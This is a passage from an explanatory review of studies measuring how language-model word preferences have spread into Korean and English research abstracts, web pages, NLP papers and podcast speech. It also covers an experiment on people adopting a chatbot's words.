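Korean marker words fell in the news collection but have risen steeply in research abstracts. Lee applied the excess-vocabulary method to 398,296 Korean abstracts published in 2,282 journals between 2018 and August 2026. Because Korean verbs take many endings, Lee first reduced each word to its dictionary form. Lee then extended the 2018 to 2022 trend to get each word's expected frequency.

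The words were used at normal rates in 2023, became more common from the second half of 2024 through 2025, and levelled off in mid-2026. The Korean verb 시사하다 ("suggest" or "imply") appeared in 21.4% of abstracts in 2026, against an expected 5.3%. A phrase meaning "beyond a mere X" rose from 0.12% of abstracts in 2019 to 4.93%.

Plain verbs became less common over the same period. 알아보다 ("look into") appeared in 1.3% of 2026 abstracts instead of the expected 5.7%, and 살펴보다 ("take a look at") in 9.9%, less than half the expected share. New research topics don't explain why authors would use these verbs less, though they can bring in new words.

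Most of the articles also have an English abstract, so Lee can compare two texts by the same authors about the same work. The English abstracts changed about a year before the Korean ones. "Additionally" appeared in 4.3% of the English abstracts in 2023, against an expected 1.9%, and in 11.2% in 2024.

This delay may help explain the result for Korean news. Juzek's data end in 2024, when the change in Korean abstracts had only just begun, and news also uses a different vocabulary from research. A late start would explain why the news showed no rise, but not why it showed a fall of 22%.

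Lee estimated how many abstracts were written or edited with a language model by picking 47 fairly rare marker words using half of the journals and counting them in the other half. Splitting the journals keeps chance rises in the selected words from inflating the result. In 2026, 60.1% of the abstracts contained at least one of the words, compared with an expected 27.0%, a gap of 33 percentage points. In the same kind of test on years before ChatGPT, the gap was never more than 2.9 points.

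As with the English estimates, 33% is a lower bound on model use only if authors are not imitating a style of writing they have read elsewhere. Lee points out that even if some are, it is still a lower bound on the share of abstracts whose wording departs from the old trend.

#### Topic and translation

A change in what Korean researchers study could also produce a gap. Lee had three language models sort the 47 words into style words and topic words. The models often disagreed, but the 12 words that all three classified as style still showed a gap of 14.7 points. Lee also paired each 2026 abstract with the older abstract from the same journal that had the most similar title. Marker words appeared in 60.1% of the new abstracts and 26.0% of the older ones paired with them, which is almost the same as the 26.1% for all older abstracts in those journals. Most of the pairs were only loosely similar,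 but the gap was still 31.3 points in the quarter of pairs with the closest titles.

Another possibility is that authors write an English abstract with a model's help and then have it translated into Korean. Lee looked for signs of translated Korean, such as frequent use of the plural ending 들, and found that most had become rarer. The share of abstracts with this ending fell from 57.8% in 2019 to 32.9% in 2026. This is weaker evidence against translation than it seems, because when Lee had OpenAI and Anthropic models translate English abstracts, only 37% and 46% of the translations contained the ending. Translations by current models may not have many of the old signs.

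The marker words are a better test. Between 31% and 34% of the models' translations contained one of the 47 words, far below the 60.1% in real abstracts. But the English originals dated from 2019, and translations of model-written English might contain more of them.

The share of articles with a Korean marker word also rose among those whose English abstracts had no English marker words, from about 24% before 2023 to 47% in 2026. But a model can write English without using any of the marker words. After allowing for this, Lee estimates that 21% to 45% of the articles whose English abstracts were untouched by a model had a Korean marker word. The low end of that range is no higher than the share before 2023, so the comparison doesn't establish that the Korean changed independently of the English.

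### The wider web

For Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, between January 2021 and July 2026. They ran the text through Open Pangram, which scores how likely a text is to come from a model, from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully machine-written). They counted any page scoring 0.2 or more as showing signs of AI writing or editing.

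By July 2026, the program found signs of AI on 10% of the pages. It had also flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, most of them presumably by mistake, so the early figures are less reliable than the later growth. Signs of AI were most common on commercial sites. In the 2026 samples, they appeared on about 9% of .com pages and 5% of .org pages, but only about 1% of university and government pages.

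Many web pages are older than ChatGPT. Among pages dated after its release, the share was 35%. But only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and they are not a random selection, so this figure doesn't describe all new pages.

Bestvater and colleagues also counted some supposed signs of AI in the dated pages. Between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2026, em dashes rose from 5.8 to 11.2 per 10,000 words. Words and phrases from a list of 27, including "delve" and "tapestry", rose from 11.9 to 26.0, and the pattern "it's not just X, it's Y" rose from 0.9 to 2.4.

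The measured increases depend heavily on the starting point. The listed words had already reached 21.4 per 10,000 by the second half of 2023, and the figure for early 2023 probably rests on few pages, since little of the web by then had been published after November 2022. From the second half of 2023, the listed words rose by only about a fifth and the "not just" pattern by a quarter, but em dashes still more than doubled.

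### "Rather than" and its relatives

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds language models, have begun to complain about papers that keep explaining what they are not doing. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) compared 4,744 papers from 2019 with 1,821 from 2026, counting several forms of antithesis, the device of setting one thing against another.

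| Construction | Uses per 1,000 words, 2019 | Uses per 1,000 words, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| rather than | 0.134 | 0.993 |
| instead of | 0.165 | 0.105 |
| as opposed to | 0.025 | 0.007 |
| X, not Y | 0.049 | 0.201 |
| not X but Y | 0.097 | 0.126 |
| not only (just, merely) X but Y | 0.079 | 0.119 |

"Rather than" became seven times as common. Authors used "instead of" and "as opposed to" less often, but those declines are far too small to explain the rise. The search understated the rise of "X, not Y" because it also picked up unrelated phrases, especially in older papers. In a sample of matches, 38% from 2019 were genuine, compared with 94% from 2026. Correcting for this turns a fourfold rise into about a tenfold one. With the same correction, "not X but Y", the form readers often associate with ChatGPT, roughly doubled in frequency.

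Zamaraeva and colleagues then gave models the titles and abstracts of 200 of the 2019 papers and asked them to write the complete papers. "Rather than" appeared 0.11 times per 1,000 words in the originals and 0.08 times in the versions by GPT-4o, from 2024, but 1.98 times in those by the much newer GPT-6-sol. On a smaller set of the same papers, three recent Claude models used it between 0.72 and 0.89 times per 1,000 words.

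They suspect that preference tuning is responsible, since they found that human raters and the automatic scoring models used in training both tend to rate answers with the construction higher. But their test of an open model, Tülu 3 8B, doesn't support this, because the model used "rather than" no more often after preference tuning than before. The pattern is strong only in commercial models, whose training data are private.

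Two of the researchers also read 1,000 uses of "rather than" without being told which year each came from, and marked the ones that annoyed them. One marked 11.5% of the 2026 uses and 1.6% of the 2019 uses, and the other marked 8.3% and none. They seldom agreed on which ones. A 2026 paper uses the phrase about eight times on average, so they estimate that around half of the 2026 papers contain at least one use that would annoy a given reader. The uses that annoyed them tended to make the rejected alternative look worse.

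The study has data from only two years, so it can't show when the rise began or how it compares with an earlier trend. After 2019, NLP conferences also began to require or strongly encourage a section on a paper's limitations, where authors have good reason to say what they did "rather than" something else. This might explain part of the increase, but it is unlikely to explain a sevenfold one.

### Longer words and flatter sentences

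*Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (Hubarava and Ineichen, 2026) uses monthly data, which allow a comparison with the earlier trend. It covers 638,937 abstracts of preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. The abstracts come from the AI, statistics and quantitative biology sections of arXiv, from 2015 to April 2026, and from the medical archive medRxiv, which starts in June 2019.

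Their method, interrupted time-series regression, fits a line to a feature's monthly average and lets the line change at ChatGPT's release:

y = β₀ + β₁t + β₂I + β₃T + ε

Here y is the average in month t. I is 0 before November 2022 and 1 from then on, T counts the months since the release, and ε is the part the line doesn't explain. β₁ is the slope before the release, β₂ is any sudden jump, and β₃ is the change in slope. To compare features measured in different units, Hubarava and Ineichen converted β₃ to a yearly figure and divided it by the feature's standard deviation before the release.

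In AI abstracts, use of the word "across" moved another 6.1 standard deviations above the old trend each year, not counting any initial jump. In the other three collections, the figure was between 3.1 and 3.9. Growth in em dash use also sped up in all four collections, by 1.5 to 2.8 standard deviations a year. A large value doesn't always mean a large change in the text, because a feature that hardly varied before 2022 has a small standard deviation.

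The abstracts also became harder to read according to standard formulas, though these don't test whether anyone finds the abstracts harder to understand. The Flesch-Kincaid grade level estimates the years of schooling a reader needs from the length of sentences and the number of syllables per word. Its yearly change rose by 0.54 grades in AI and 0.17 in medicine. After three years, an AI abstract would be about 1.6 grades above the old trend. Longer words account for about 82% of this increase in AI and 54% in medicine.

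Sentence structure changed as well. Hubarava and Ineichen used a program that links each word to the word it depends on, producing a tree for every sentence. A clause inside another clause makes the tree deeper. In all four collections, the trend in maximum depth turned downwards, by 1.3 to 2.1 standard deviations a year. Modifiers before a noun also became more common relative to phrases after it, as when "the accuracy of the model" becomes "model accuracy". Clark and colleagues found a similar piling up of nouns in the newest models.

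Changes in other features varied by field. Hedging, the use of cautious words, slowed or declined relative to its earlier trend in the three arXiv collections but moved the other way in medicine. Titles often didn't change in the same way as abstracts. In quantitative biology, the two changed in the same direction for only 51% of features, about what we'd expect by chance.

The date of the change fits the arrival of ChatGPT. Hubarava and Ineichen tried other dates in 20 comparisons, and November 2022 gave the largest change in slope in 19. But some earlier dates also gave changes, so the prose was already drifting. The baseline is weakest for medRxiv, which has only 41 months of data before the release, most of them during the pandemic. Translation software, editorial habits or fashion could also have contributed, and the researchers do not claim that language models caused the whole change.

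### Editing or uptake?

Longer words, flatter sentences and more uses of "rather than" could come from models that edit the text, or from people who picked up the style through reading. Neither Hubarava and Ineichen nor Zamaraeva and colleagues can tell which, because they don't know who used a model. Zamaraeva and colleagues compared the first and latest versions of 793 papers from 2026 and found slightly more uses of "rather than" in the later ones. Authors evidently didn't remove the phrase when revising, but they may have used a model to revise too.

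In student writing, too, it is hard to tell whether people changed their own style or used a language model to edit their work. Mak and Walasek (2025), as summarised by Zamaraeva and colleagues, examined 4,820 student reports from 2016 to 2025 and found that vocabulary and formality changed after ChatGPT, and that the tone became more positive. GPT produced several of the same changes when it rewrote older reports. Editing would therefore be enough to explain those changes, though some students may also have changed their own style.

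The Pew figures can't separate them either. The detector recognises AI writing by its style, so it could flag the work of someone who had picked up that style as machine-written. Searching for the models' phrases only on pages classified as human would then understate the uptake.

The change in Korean abstracts looks more like whole texts being edited with a model than authors picking up words one at a time. In 2019, abstracts with one of five rising words were about as likely as others to contain the plain verb 살펴보다. By 2026, the verb appeared in 7.3% of abstracts with a rising word and 12.7% of those without one. The clustering of marker words in English papers also suggests that whole texts were rewritten, but in both cases an author could have adopted the whole style without using a model.

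Some of the modest rise in news could come from journalists picking up the words themselves, since they read a lot and usually write fluently without help. Juzek suggests that repeated exposure leads people to accept the models' words, but he has no record of which articles a model helped to write, and he treats the link as a correlation.

The Korean word 구조적 ("structural") is the best candidate for a word that people have picked up themselves. It appeared in 2.4% of abstracts in 2022 and 15.1% in 2026. Lee had five models write, polish, rewrite or translate abstracts under 16 set-ups, and the word appeared in no more than 6% of the results from any set-up. Authors may have used some other model that favours the word, or they may have started to use it more themselves. If they did start to use it more themselves, some of the increase in other words may also have come from people, as Lee acknowledges.

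## Do people use these words in unscripted speech?

Unscripted speech shows better than writing whether people have picked up these words, because speakers can't paste in a sentence from ChatGPT or accept a suggested edit as they talk.

Researchers began with academic talks, which are easy to find online. For *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected more than 1,000 talks and 30,000 abstracts from three machine-learning conferences. They tracked eight words that ChatGPT uses especially often, including "significant", "crucial" and "additionally". At one conference, which had 118 to 166 talks a year, speakers used these words more often in 2024 than in 2021 and 2022. The rise was smaller than in the abstracts, but much larger than the usual change for other groups of words that were about as common.

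Conference speakers usually prepare, though, and Geng and colleagues acknowledge that some may have used a model to write their talks or slides. A talk also summarises a paper, which may already contain the words. Another problem is that the transcription software probably changed partway through the comparison, since the conference subtitles mostly had "ok" in 2021 and 2022 but "okay" in 2023 and 2024.

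Yakura and colleagues avoided this last problem by transcribing every recording with the same program. They examined 360,445 academic talks from the YouTube channels of 20,622 research institutions and found that "delve", "comprehend", "boast", "swift" and "meticulous" became more common after ChatGPT's release. Most of these speakers had also prepared their talks, so the researchers used podcasts for their main test.

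### Finding unscripted conversation

The July 2026 version of Yakura and colleagues' study uses a larger collection of podcasts and a stricter filter than earlier versions. They gathered 1,407,131 English-language episodes, published between January 2017 and April 2026, from a public catalogue. They took podcasts on science and technology, education, business and sports, and added a mixed sample from the rest of the catalogue.

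A program checked ten minutes from the middle of each episode for at least two speakers and four exchanges, which left 931,450 episodes. Because two people can also read a script together, the researchers trained a second program to recognise spontaneous speech by its sound. Three assistants, who didn't know what the study was about, rated short clips from 399 episodes by listening for fillers such as "um", repetitions, corrections and hesitations. Five or more in 30 seconds counted as a sign of spontaneous speech. After training on these ratings, the program was right about 90% of the time on episodes not used in training. The 824,634 episodes that passed contain 737,083 hours of talk.

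A search for "swift" also finds Taylor Swift, a programming language and a banking network, so the researchers used a language model to read each occurrence of the marker words and remove the irrelevant ones. The result for "delve" holds with or without this step.

### A counterfactual for each word

The method, synthetic control, comes from research on public policy. To estimate what an anti-smoking programme did in California, for example, economists compared the state with a weighted average of other states where smoking had previously followed the same path. Yakura and colleagues did the same with words. For each marker word, they found 100 "donor" words whose use had most closely followed its own over the six years before ChatGPT, and combined them:

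synthetic(t) = w₁y₁(t) + w₂y₂(t) + … + w₁₀₀y₁₀₀(t)

Here y₁(t) is the use of the first donor word in month t, and w₁ is its weight. The weights are all zero or more and add up to one. The researchers chose them so that the weighted average matched the marker word's use as closely as possible before the release. For "delve" in science and technology podcasts, the main donors were "arc" (24%), "dose" (20%), "convey" (16%), "trauma" (12%) and "Mars" (11%). Their unrelated meanings don't matter because the method matches words only on how their use changed over time.

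After the release, the same weighted average gives the counterfactual. The gap between it and the real use of "delve" measures ChatGPT's effect if three assumptions hold:

- Speakers did not change their usage in anticipation of the release.
- The match before the release was close and lasted long enough to be more than luck.
- The release did not affect the donor words.

The third assumption is the hardest to defend. Scientific American's *ChatGPT Is Changing the Words We Use in Conversation* described an earlier version of the study that used synonyms as comparison words, such as "examine" and "explore" for "delve". But people who start saying "delve" may say "explore" less often, which would lower the counterfactual and make the gap look too large. The new version excludes the 20 words closest in meaning to each marker word. It also uses only comparison words with a GPT score near zero,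 meaning that the models neither favour nor avoid them.

Before the release, the weighted average for "delve" was typically off by about 13% in any one month. In the 18 months afterwards, the typical gap was about twice as large. To see how often this happens by chance, the researchers treated each of the 100 donor words as if it were a marker word and built a counterfactual for it. None had as large an increase in its gap as "delve". The probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 101, or about 1%, the lowest value this placebo test can give with 100 words.

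### Which words rose, and where

Yakura and colleagues measured the gap for "delve" in months 13 to 18 after the release, from December 2023 to May 2024.

| Podcasts | Use of "delve" compared with the counterfactual | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | +22% to +63% |
| Education | +32% | −5% to +75% |
| Business | +31% | 0% to +67% |
| Mixed sample | +9% | −15% to +32% |
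| Sports | −7% | −40% to +41% |

The rise in "delve" is clear in science and technology podcasts and likely in business and education ones. The interval for sports is so wide that use of the word could have risen or fallen by 40%. The mixed sample, which is the best guide to podcasts in general, shows no clear rise. The good evidence for "delve" therefore comes from podcasts on subjects close to academic and professional life, a narrower group than the researchers suggest when they describe a change in human speech "at a population scale". The months studied were also close to the word's peak, and its use later fell back.

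All these figures are relative. If "delve" would otherwise have appeared in 1% of episodes (an invented figure), a 44% rise would take it to 1.44%, and more than 98% of episodes would still not contain it.

The researchers then repeated the analysis for 3,535 words that were common enough in science and technology podcasts. For each word, they fitted a line to the gap between actual and expected use and measured how much the line's slope changed at the release. Hubarava and Ineichen used a similar regression on preprint abstracts, but they fitted it to each word's actual use instead of the gap.

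Twenty-eight of the 36 words with the highest GPT scores rose relative to their counterfactuals. For 13 of these, including "showcase", "boast", "meticulous" and "intricacies", the 95% interval excluded zero. The other eight fell, two of them clearly. One of the two was "underscore", which has the second-highest GPT score and had become ten times as common in PubMed abstracts. Speakers evidently don't pick up every word that models use unusually often, even one that spreads quickly in writing.

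The average change in slope for the 36 words was 0.030 on a logarithmic scale, or about 7% a year. After 18 months, an average word would be about 11% above its counterfactual. Yakura and colleagues also report that the typical word peaked at about 50% above its counterfactual, but that figure uses each word's highest point, which random variation tends to exaggerate.

The change was larger for words that the models prefer more strongly. The average change was 0.013 for the top tenth of words by GPT score and 0.004 for all 3,535. When the researchers shuffled the scores among the words at random, the average for the top 36 went above 0.013 in about one shuffle in 20. Leaving out "delve" lowered the actual average for the top 36 only slightly, to 0.027.

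Words that ChatGPT avoids did not become less common. Their average change in slope was −0.002, well within the range expected by chance. This makes sense if people pick up words by seeing or hearing them often, since they are less likely to notice that a word is missing. A small drop in a common word would also be hard to detect. If "explore" appeared in 10% of episodes and "delve" replaced it in four of every thousand episodes, the share with "explore" would drop only to 9.6%.

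Without a fall, the podcasts are limited evidence of homogenisation. *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* (2026), an article on how languages evolve, accepts that the study links the models' preferences to changes in speech. But it argues that showing convergence across a population would require evidence that the alternatives people choose between have become less varied. If more people say "delve" but keep saying "explore" and "look into", variety could even increase.

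### Seventeen podcasts, before and after

Anderson and colleagues used a smaller collection and a simpler method. They compared the frequency of 20 marker words before and after 2022 in 1,326 episodes (22.1 million words) of 17 popular science and technology podcasts, such as *Radiolab* and *EconTalk*. For each podcast, they used the same number of episodes from each period. They listened to a sample episode of each candidate podcast to check that it was unscripted.

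Fourteen of the words became more common, and the rise was statistically significant for five: "surpass", "boast", "strategically", "align" and "significant". Six became less common, two of them significantly ("crucial" and "realm"). On a weighted average, use of the 20 words rose by about 23%. For comparison, the researchers also tracked 87 synonyms of marker words. Use of 42 rose and use of 45 fell, and the weighted average rose by only 3%, which could easily be chance.

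"Delve" rose by 47%, from 2.93 to 4.30 uses per million words. That is close to the 44% rise in the larger study, but it was not statistically significant because speakers used the word so rarely. The earlier episodes have about 10.5 million words and the later ones about 11.6 million, so speakers said "delve" roughly 31 times before and 50 times after. At a constant rate, those 81 uses would have split into about 39 and 42. A difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in eleven, and researchers usually want less than one in 20. The true uncertainty is greater because one guest can say "delve" several times.

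"Delve", "boast", "surpass" and "meticulous" rose in both studies, but the results for some other words differed. In the 17 podcasts, "crucial" fell by 25% and "groundbreaking" by 41%, whereas both rose in the larger study. This may be because the smaller study compares raw frequencies, while the larger one measures each word against a set of comparison words. A word that fell less than its comparison words would count as a fall in the smaller study and a rise in the larger one. Chance could also explain the difference, at least for "groundbreaking", which speakers used only about 34 times before and 22 times after.

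The mix of podcasts also changed. Anderson and colleagues matched the number of episodes but not their length, and Lex Fridman's long interviews supplied 21% of the words in the earlier period and 31% in the later one. If Fridman or his guests use marker words more than other speakers do, the total would rise even if nobody had changed how they talk.

"Delve" is rare in conversation. Based on its rates per million words, someone listening to speech at 150 words a minute would have heard it about once every 38 hours before 2022 and once every 26 hours afterwards. It was more common in PubMed abstracts, where it appeared about 22 times per million words in 2024.

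Anderson and colleagues suggest that if the rise is much steeper in writing than in speech, much of the written rise may come from people using models as tools. Their figures fit Holzwarth and colleagues' view that direct editing has a larger effect than changes in people's own vocabulary. In 2024, "delves" appeared in 28 times as many biomedical abstracts as expected. If authors' own use of the word had grown by only about half, as it did among science podcasters, that growth would explain very little of the rise. But speech is an imperfect guide to writing, and a formal word may spread faster among people who write formal prose.

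### Were the words rising anyway?

Many marker words were already becoming more common in scientific writing before 2022. Anderson and colleagues point out that new expressions sometimes spread quickly without machines, as "touch base" and "awesome" did in the mid-2000s. Marker words might have started spreading quickly on their own around the time ChatGPT came out, and the models might overuse them because people already liked them. Comparing two periods can't rule this out, and the researchers leave the cause open.

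Synthetic control solves part of the problem. If a marker word was rising steadily before the release, the weighted average of its donors was rising too, and the counterfactual continues that rise. But the method can't account for a word that was about to spread faster on its own.

Yakura and colleagues reply with a second placebo test, which uses false release dates. For each of 28 earlier months, they pretended that ChatGPT had come out then and measured how much the slopes of the 36 top words changed over the following 18 months. The average change across these false dates was close to zero (0.0004). At the real release date it was 0.033, higher than at any false date.

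This test is weaker than it looks, because the researchers fitted the counterfactuals to the full six years before the release and did not refit them for each false date. The gaps between the counterfactuals and actual use in those years were therefore bound to be small, however use of the words changed. A stricter test would fit each counterfactual only to data from before the false date and check how well it predicted later use.

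The comparison between words is better evidence. The researchers fitted the counterfactuals for all 3,535 words in the same way, yet the words ChatGPT uses unusually often moved furthest above their counterfactuals. If these words were about to become more common anyway, there must be some reason why so many of them did so at about the same time. Juzek and Ward suggest one possible explanation, which is that the models were trained to match the preferences of raters who already liked words coming into fashion. Even then, the models may have sped up the change, which Anderson and colleagues say would itself be significant.

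Yakura and colleagues also point to their experiment, in which participants picked up words that chatbots had been randomly assigned to use. The random assignment rules out participants' existing preferences as the explanation, but the experiment can't show why certain words became more common in podcasts.

#### A change of subject

People also talked more about AI after ChatGPT came out. Yakura and colleagues looked for the largest changes in word use in science and technology podcasts, regardless of GPT scores, and found that "pandemic" and "vaccine" had become less common while "gpu" and "python" had become more common. They argue that the marker words are different because those words have no obvious connection to language models.

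That is convincing for "delve" and "meticulous", but less so for "surpass", "innovative" and "groundbreaking", which are natural words for describing progress in AI. Anderson and colleagues have the same concern about "align", because researchers talk about aligning AI with human values.

### Did the donor words change too?

Yakura and colleagues acknowledge that ChatGPT may have affected the whole language, including the donor words. But they argue that a gap between the words ChatGPT favours and the words it treats neutrally would still reflect its preferences.

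This supports the direction of the effect better than its size. If ChatGPT had made the donor words 5% less common, the true effect on "delve" would be about 37% instead of 44%. If it had made them more common, the effect would be more than 44%.

Donor words can also change for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT. "Dose" makes up a fifth of the counterfactual for "delve", and people may have said it less as they stopped talking about vaccines. A 30% fall in "dose" would lower the counterfactual by about 6%, and correcting for that would reduce the estimated rise in "delve" to about 35%. So one bad donor word could distort the estimate, but it probably couldn't account for the whole rise.

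The gap remained when the researchers chose or weighted donors in other ways, though the evidence was weaker than in the main analysis. When they dropped the rules on synonyms and GPT scores, the placebo test gave a probability of 5%. When they weighted donors by how similar their past use was to that of "delve", it gave 4%. With only ten donors, it gave 9%, the lowest that version of the test can give.

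### Introductions and notes

Even a spontaneous podcast can have scripted parts. Hosts often read out an introduction or an advertisement, and a model might write a phrase like "today we delve into" for one. Yakura and colleagues judged whether each episode was spontaneous from its middle, but they counted words in the whole transcript, and their episodes average 54 minutes. Since they measured document frequency, a single "delve" in the introduction was enough for an episode to count.

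They argue that podcast speakers mostly choose their words in the moment, even when they have planned the format. Use of "delve" in science and technology podcasts rose by about half even when they excluded the ten shows that used it most. The rise therefore isn't due to just a few hosts, but thousands of hosts could have started using ChatGPT to write their introductions.

Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that their podcasts contain some scripted advertisements and prepared questions, which they consider a small part of each episode. But "delve" is so rare that even a little scripted speech could affect the result. They found 50 uses in the later episodes, compared with about 34 expected at the earlier rate, so 16 additional scripted uses would explain the whole rise. Counting only guests' answers to questions would be a better test, since guests seldom read out introductions or advertisements.

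Notes are harder to deal with. A guest who prepares with ChatGPT may remember a phrase from her notes and say it with the hesitations of ordinary speech. The filter would rightly classify this as spontaneous. She would be choosing the word without a model's help at that moment, but she might only be remembering it briefly from one document, without any lasting change in her vocabulary.

### Picking up words from other people

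Neither study recorded which speakers use chatbots. The linguist Emily Bender told *The Atlantic* that even people who don't use AI can end up repeating its language (reported in Fortune, 2025). The podcast researchers suggested in a Worldcrunch interview about their earlier data that people may also pick up the words from friends who use ChatGPT at work.

Yakura and colleagues illustrate second-hand influence with a simulation of 2,000 speakers, each connected to about six others. At each step, one speaker usually copied the word preference of a random neighbour. They then added a source that, like a chatbot, never changed its preference, and connected it to between 0.5% and 10% of the speakers. The source's preferred word also spread to speakers not directly connected to it. The simulation assumes that people copy one another, so it shows how second-hand influence could work but not how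 much of it there is.

Speakers may have picked up these words second-hand, so a rise in their use on podcasts can't show how talking to a chatbot affects the user. The rise can still support the claim that ChatGPT's release changed how people speak, because synthetic control measures the release's total effect, including second-hand exposure. It also still counts as uptake, because speakers choose the words themselves.

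It also can't show that any particular person changed. Podcast hosts and guests change all the time, so a word can become more common because different people are speaking. Anderson and colleagues say that to settle the question, researchers would have to follow the same speakers over time and record how much they use AI and how much of its language they encounter.

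## Does a conversation with a chatbot change a person's own word choice?

Unlike podcasts, experiments can show how talking to a chatbot affects the user's own speech, because researchers control which words the chatbot uses and then record what people say without it.

### How speakers settle on a word

People who talk to each other tend to settle on the same names for things. In one classic task, a speaker describes abstract figures to a partner over several rounds. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, give the example of a figure first described as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front" and, by the end, as "the ice skater". Researchers call the tendency to reuse a partner's words lexical alignment.

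*A model of rational interlocutors* (Wu and Cai, 2026) reviews several decades of experiments on word choice in conversation. In 1996, Brennan and Clark described shared names as "conceptual pacts", temporary agreements between particular partners about how to think of a thing. A later experiment found that people had more trouble understanding a new name for a familiar object when the partner who had introduced the old name used it than when someone else did.

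People also align with machines. In *The role of beliefs in lexical alignment*, Branigan, Pickering and colleagues told participants they were playing a picture-naming game with either a person or a computer, but the researchers had scripted all the partner's responses. Participants tended to repeat the names their partner used for things, in both typed and spoken games, and they did so more often when they thought the partner was a computer. They also aligned more with a computer presented as basic than with one presented as advanced, even though the two behaved identically.

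### Why people reuse a partner's words

*Linguistic alignment between humans and computers* distinguishes automatic processes within the language system from processes that depend on what speakers believe about their partner. The latter include social motives and the wish to be understood.

The automatic process is priming, in which hearing or reading a word makes it easier to retrieve for a while. Garrod and Pickering argue in *Why is conversation so easy?* that automatic alignment makes conversation easier than giving a speech. If priming were the only cause of alignment, people should align equally with a person and a computer that use the same words.

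Branigan and colleagues' results suggest that a wish to be understood also matters. If you think a computer has a small vocabulary, it's safest to use its word for a picture. People seem to do the same with other partners they consider less able. In a naming game that Wu and Cai describe, Mandarin speakers reused more words when they were told their partner was a child or non-native speaker than when they were told it was a native adult, though all the partners were recordings. People also slow down when they talk to voice assistants.

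Social motives could have the opposite effect, since people may copy someone whose language they admire. Language learners in typed conversations aligned more with native speakers than with non-native ones. The non-native partner's supposed proficiency made no detectable difference, so status may have mattered more than skill. Yakura and colleagues suggest that prestige also helps ChatGPT's words spread, because people find its prose articulate and authoritative, so a word like "delve" seems sophisticated.

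These explanations lead to different predictions about modern chatbots. Wu and Cai argue that the extra alignment with computers should weaken, because people no longer think of chatbots as poor language users. Priming should work as it always has. Imitation for prestige should depend on the word, and people would be more likely to copy "delve" than "cup" for this reason.

### A picture game with a chatbot

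In April 2026, Yakura and colleagues ran an experiment whose plan they had registered in advance. They analysed results from 496 people recruited online. The experiment used 18 pairs of everyday synonyms, such as "mug" and "cup", "fix" and "repair", or "glossy" and "shiny". Each participant encountered three pairs of nouns, three of verbs and three of adjectives. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two versions of the chatbot. For example, one version always used "cup" and the other always used "mug".

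The experiment began with a picture game of 12 rounds. In each round, participants saw six pictures and exchanged text messages with the chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o, to find out which one it had been given. Each of the chatbot's nine words came up in four rounds. After learning the right answer, participants recorded a spoken description of the picture. They used the chatbot's word 61% of the time and the other word in the pair 17% of the time. The remaining descriptions are harder to classify because people could use both words or neither.

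After three minutes of number and pattern puzzles, participants described three new pictures aloud, with no chatbot present, so that a future human player could identify the pictures. Participants used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other word 23% of the time. The difference appeared for nouns, verbs and adjectives.

The researchers next asked participants whether they had noticed anything about the chatbot's language. Only 15 of the 496 had noticed the pattern in its vocabulary. Finally, participants saw nine pictures and chose which of two words they preferred for each, picking the chatbot's word 63% of the time.

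#### What random assignment rules out

Each person was randomly assigned the word they encountered, so the result can't come from people's existing preferences or a word's popularity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of people prefer "cup" to "mug". If the chatbot had no influence, 80% of the people whose chatbot used "cup" would choose its word, as would 20% of the people whose chatbot used "mug". With equal groups, the average is 50%. The 63% in the forced choice is 13 points higher, a difference far too large to be due to chance with this many participants.

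#### How large was the effect?

Yakura and colleagues report that use of the chatbot's words increased by 36 percentage points in the descriptions of new pictures. This figure compares people whose chatbot used a word with people whose chatbot used its synonym. No group had a chatbot that used neither. If both words influence people equally, people would have used each one about 40% of the time without a chatbot, midway between the 58% and 23% observed in the two groups. Encountering a word would then have raised its use by about 18 points, and encountering its synonym would have lowered it by the same amount.

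The gap between the two words was 44 points during the game and about 36 points after the puzzles, so roughly four fifths of it remained. In the forced choice, it fell to 26 points (63% against 37%). The effect could have been fading, or seeing both words side by side could have reminded people of the one they would normally use.

### Is it a lasting change?

Yakura and colleagues interpret the result as entrenchment, a lasting rise in how readily a word comes to mind, caused by repeated exposure. The effect outlasted the conversation and carried over to new pictures and an imagined new listener, so it was more than an agreement with one partner about which words to use. But the test came only a few minutes later, so it can't distinguish entrenchment from priming that hadn't worn off. The researchers acknowledge that a single session captures only an early signal.

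The new descriptions were also still part of the game. Participants had just spent 12 rounds learning which words helped to identify a picture, and they were now helping a future player identify pictures. They might have reused "mug" because it had worked, and gone back to "cup" after the game. In the forced choice, participants only had to state a preference, so this objection applies less there, and the effect was smaller.

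Priming and a wish to be understood could both have contributed to the change. Yakura and colleagues take the low number of people who noticed the pattern as a sign that the change was implicit, but a participant could deliberately repeat "mug" to be clear without realising that the chatbot never used "cup".

Prestige probably contributed little, because the researchers chose familiar words with no strong difference in formality. This helps the experiment isolate the effect of exposure, but limits what it can explain about "delve". A person who switches from "cup" to "mug" already uses both words, whereas someone who starts saying "delve" in conversation may previously have only recognised it. A rare word might be harder to adopt, or easier because it is more memorable.

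The experiment also had no human partner for comparison, so it can't show whether a chatbot influences people more than another person would. Yakura and colleagues say the effect is similar in size to those in studies of human conversation, but those studies used different tasks.

The chatbot also had instructions to keep using its assigned word even if the participant used the other one, whereas ordinary chatbots often adopt the user's words.

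### Alignment in real chats

Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, measured this in WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, using up to 5,000 conversations in each of eight languages. The measure is called convergence. For a given word, a user's convergence on the model is

convergence = P(word in user's reply, given that it was in the model's message) − P(word in user's reply)

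If "recipe" appeared in 5% of a user's replies overall but in 19% of their replies to model messages containing the word (invented figures), convergence would be 0.14, the difference between the two rates. A convergence of zero would mean that the model's use of the word made no difference.

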